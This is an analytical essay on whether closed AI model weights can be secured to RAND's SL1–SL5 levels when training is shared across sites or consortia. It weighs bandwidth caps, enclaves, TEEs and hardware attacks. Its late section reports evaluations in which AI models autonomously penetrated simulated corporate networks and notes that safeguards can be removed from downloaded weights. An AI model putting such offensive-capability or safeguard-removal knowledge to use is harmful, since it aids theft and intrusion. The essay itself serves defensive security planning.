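A small consortium of vetted companies with attested hardware could plausibly reach SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. No arrangement that puts a closed model's weights on other parties' machines appears to reach SL4 or SL5, which are meant to stop governments. The main obstacle is that both levels limit how much data may leave a building, and sites that train together have to send each other a lot of it.

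### The five levels

RAND (2024) defined the levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report based on interviews with about 30 experts. Each level corresponds to an attacker with a given amount of skill, time and money.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, $10,000 |
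| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with less money but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, plus the powers of a state |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

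RAND lists security measures for each level, and each list includes the measures for all lower levels. The lists are benchmarks, so a company that lacks one measure may still reach the same goal another way. They date from 2024, when RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

The lower levels already restrict where the weights can be kept. At SL1, employees keep sensitive data on the organization's own devices, networks and cloud accounts. SL2 requires the developer to keep weights only on servers, in guarded data centers that admit only authorized people. The developer must also either block copies that break these rules or regularly search its network for them.

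At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that do nothing else. At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints separate those machines from any public area. Even authorized employees work through software that makes copying difficult, and no third-party service has access. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights. Each full copy, such as one for a new data center, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

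SL4 requires a protected setup, either one machine or a whole data center, that is physically separate from the outside world. Hardware limits the total data leaving it to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5% a year in RAND's example. RAND also lists confidential computing at this level, but it specifies a TEE that withstands physical attack and notes that GPU TEEs in 2024 did not.

At SL5, RAND expects the developer to train on a completely isolated network and let at most 50 gigabytes a month leave it by any means. Nobody may work with the system alone, and outside hardware may come only from thoroughly vetted suppliers.

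### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the top level in more detail. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security engineers from AI companies. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Its main case is a company that is close to fully automating its AI research.

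Several of the draft's requirements affect distributed training:

- **Network:** The developer trains on a network with no outside connections. The network can join several buildings, but traffic between them has to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers.
- **Weights:** Within that network, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves." Each enclave occupies a single facility, and enclaves may not connect directly to one another.
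- **Bandwidth:** Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.
- **Chips:** AI chips must keep the host computer out of their memory without relying on the CPU, and must resist or detect tampering.
- **Staff:** Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times.
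- **Suppliers:** The developer continuously assesses its suppliers, tests a sample of AI chips before accepting them, and inspects critical components for tampering.

Current NVIDIA hardware does not meet the chip requirement. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell's memory isolation depends on the CPU's TEE, which TEE.fail attacked.

They write that geographically distributed training "may prove infeasible" under the bandwidth cap. As a speculative alternative, they suggest reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media. They have not set a figure for the cap and leave open whether any long-distance connection can be made safe from a capable state. If one can, later versions might allow more bandwidth.

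### Why training updates conflict with a bandwidth cap

Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, and the developer wants a thief to need a full year to copy them over the network. The cap is then

10¹² bytes ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 32 kilobytes a second

A 10-gigabyte training update is 1% of the model's size, so sending it takes 1% of a year, or about 3.6 days. A site could send only about 100 updates a year.

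More generally, if a run has n rounds and each update is a fraction f of the model's size, a site sends n × f times the model's size during the run. If n × f is at least 1, a connection fast enough for training is also fast enough to send out a full copy of the model before training ends.

Covenant-72B was far past that point. Each 2-gigabyte update was about 1.4% of the 144-gigabyte model. At the computing speed assumed earlier, the run needed about 4,700 rounds, so a site that took part throughout would have sent about 65 times the model's size. At that average rate, it could have sent a complete copy of the model in about a day.

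RAND's example cap for SL4 would allow 7.2 gigabytes a year for a model of that size. A site would use this up in three or four updates, or a little over an hour of training. RAND also advises calculating such limits as if each weight took only 4 bits, because a copy compressed that far can still work well. The allowance would then be 1.8 gigabytes a year, which is less than one update.

Even without that adjustment, each update in a 100-round run could be at most 0.05% of the model's size to stay under the 5% cap. That is 28 times smaller than Covenant-72B's already compressed updates, in a run with 47 times fewer rounds. Better compression might achieve part of this, but it would probably reduce quality considerably.

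RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month would allow 25 Covenant-72B updates, or about nine hours of training. It would also allow someone to steal the model, since a 4-bit copy takes 36 gigabytes. RAND wrote its limits for models of a terabyte or more, so a smaller model would need a stricter limit.

A filter that let only updates through would not solve the problem, because an update is a long list of numbers and a thief who controlled the training software could hide pieces of the weights in it. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to hold even when every other defense has failed, so exempting anything that looks like an update would defeat the cap's purpose.

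Physical delivery gets around the cap, since a drive can carry a terabyte as easily as 10 gigabytes, but it is slow. At Covenant-72B's pace of about 40 seconds per step, a site exchanging updates once a day would take about 2,160 steps between exchanges, compared with 30 in that run and 500 in DiLoCo. In Project Tapestry's tests, merging the weights half as often made the result about a third worse. Reinforcement learning might be affected less, because the machines spend most of their time generating attempts and take fewer training steps a day. Every site would still have to be an SL5 facility, so physical delivery could help a developer that owns several of them but would do little for a pool of outside contributors.

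### How far each route gets

Neither RAND nor Thiergart and colleagues rate open pools. The ratings below are inferences from their requirements and don't account for whether a route is affordable.

| Route | Highest plausible level | Requirement it fails first |
|---|---|---|
| Open pool on ordinary machines | None | SL1: weights stay on the developer's own devices, networks and cloud accounts |
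| Open pool with split weights | None | SL1: same, because contributors can read their slices |
| Open pool with attested machines on the owners' premises | SL1 | SL2: guarded data centers |
| Open pool using secure multiparty computation | SL1 | SL2: an attacker with $10,000 could rent enough machines to collect matching shares |
| Vetted consortium on ordinary machines | SL2 | SL3: no third-party access to the weights |
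| Vetted consortium with attested machines in inspected data centers | SL3 | SL4: the output cap, and a TEE that withstands physical attack |
| Developer's own data centers, linked for training | SL3 | SL4: the output cap |
| Homomorphic encryption | SL3 | SL4: weights stay in protected setups, if encrypted copies count |
| Public base model from a pool, private fine-tuning at one site | The level of the developer's own site | None, because the pool never holds the closed weights |

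A closed model with a delayed release gets the same rating as whichever route the developer uses to train it.

The SL1 rating for attested machines in homes and offices is generous. The equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs less than $1,000, which an SL2 attacker could afford and a skilled amateur might too. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way around an organization's main defenses. In a data-parallel pool, every contributor's server holds such a copy.

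In a pool using multiparty computation, an attacker with $10,000 could run ten machines for 20 hours at $50 an hour each. That might be long enough for the attacker to get both shares of some pair's weights, especially if the developer reassigns the pairs often. Limiting the pool to vetted members would be safer, but the data transfer would still make a large run unaffordable.

Homomorphic encryption is the hardest route to rate. Contributors never hold readable weights, so the security of their buildings and the trustworthiness of their staff matter much less, and the developer could keep the key at a well-protected site. But at SL4 RAND requires the developer to store weights only in protected setups, and makes no explicit exception for encrypted copies. A state could also keep the encrypted weights for years in the hope of stealing the key or breaking the scheme. The estimated 300,000-fold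 slowdown rules this route out for large models at any security level.

A vetted consortium using ordinary machines could meet SL2 because RAND does not count insiders among the attackers at that level. RAND does count them at SL3, and each member's administrators are in effect insiders who can read the whole model.

The last route in the table avoids these problems because the pool trains only a public model. RAND leaves public models out of its scale because securing one copy is pointless when anyone can download another.

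### The best case for a vetted, attested consortium

Suppose five established companies each set aside a locked room of confidential-computing servers for a training run. The developer inspects the rooms, checks the staff and releases the weights only to machines that pass attestation. The five rooms could reasonably count as a few centrally managed places to keep the weights. The developer need not own the buildings, because RAND also accepts cloud hosting at SL3 if the network and machines are dedicated to the run. If the hardware works as intended, only the developer's approved program can read the weights, which arguably meets the ban on third-party access.

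At SL3, RAND asks for two independent layers of security, each of which must hold even if the other fails completely. The guarded room and the TEE do not quite meet that requirement. If the guards fail, an intruder can attach a device to the server's memory and defeat the TEE. If the TEE fails because of a software flaw, a member's administrator may be able to read the weights without entering the room. RAND's hourly sweeps for intruders would help, but the device used in the DDRop attack takes only minutes to install. The developer could add a layer by posting its own guards or by using an enclosure that erases the keys when someone opens it.

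A member's existing security certificates would not be enough to establish that it meets the higher levels. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* identifies gaps in current standards, including that they do not define model weights and checkpoints as critical data. The developer would have to inspect for those gaps itself. Each additional member also increases the risk of a leak.

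SL3 therefore seems achievable with a few good members and some extra work. The argument for SL4 is weaker, but not absurd. RAND allows several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights, and thinks a specialized cloud service might provide one, though a standard service probably can't. The developer could argue that encrypted updates passing between two protected sites are never readable outside them, so the cap should apply only to data leaving the group. This argument would be stronger if a simple hardware device at each site encrypted all outgoing data so that only the other sites could read it. If the site's own software could neither see the keys nor change the destination, a thief inside one site would also have to break the encryption or get into another site.

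However, RAND applies the cap to all network connections between a protected setup and the outside. Thiergart and colleagues bar direct connections between enclaves at SL5, even though they allow encrypted links elsewhere on the same network. The argument also does not address the lack of protection against physical attack, or the possibility that a government orders a member to open the room. RAND warns that its analysis understates the danger for organizations in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically. A consortium spread over several countries would have to consider this danger in each of them.

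RAND's experts disagreed about much of this. Some thought output caps were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt it. Opinions on the top levels ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the view that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer that agreed with the critics of output caps could reasonably reject the main objection to an SL4 consortium, but it would still need better hardware.

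### Whether the attacker assumptions from 2024 still hold

RAND describes attackers by the people and money available to them, and AI has changed what a given budget can buy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had reviewed the network's security design and had not planted any way to break in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

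The institute's blog post gives a median cost of $168 per attempt, so RAND's amateur, who has $1,000, could pay for five. In 2024 RAND assumed that this person had limited skills, but someone with access to such a model would need much less skill of their own.

AI models' cyber capabilities have improved quickly. In an earlier test, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

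The Zero Energy result does not show that anyone can now break into a well-run data center, because the network had no security team watching it, a setup error gave the models a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public version. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests against real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for an earlier model, but none in the top category.

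Safeguards offer limited reassurance, because people who download a model's weights can remove the safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models' lag behind closed models in cyber tests, which was 6 to 10 months in 2025, had narrowed. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

RAND expected some of its estimates to become outdated quickly, and noted that new tools make existing attacks more accessible. A developer should probably assume that the 2024 list for SL3 now stops somewhat weaker attackers than RAND intended. This matters especially for a consortium, which depends on internet-connected software such as the key broker, the attestation service and the training program. Even in 2024, RAND thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable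 state. AI hacking tools are much less useful against locked rooms and output caps, since software can't open a server case or push more data through a cable than the hardware allows. Developers can also use the models behind these tools to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

### What developers have committed to

Public commitments are less demanding than SL5. RAND noted in 2024 that several companies had policies linking a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Such policies often named the attackers a model should be protected from, but did not yet specify concrete security measures. As of May 2025, the security level in force under Anthropic's policy was roughly equivalent to SL3. It aimed to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but excluded state operations aimed specifically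 at the company.

Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft SL5 standard, but Thiergart and colleagues state that contributors do not necessarily endorse it. The task force aims to give companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so, and preparing for that option does not commit a company to using it.

The draft also applies only to models that a company designates as needing this protection. A model like Covenant-72B would be unlikely to qualify. A company selling access to a closed model of that kind would mainly have to worry about competitors, criminals and its partners' employees, so SL3 would usually be enough.
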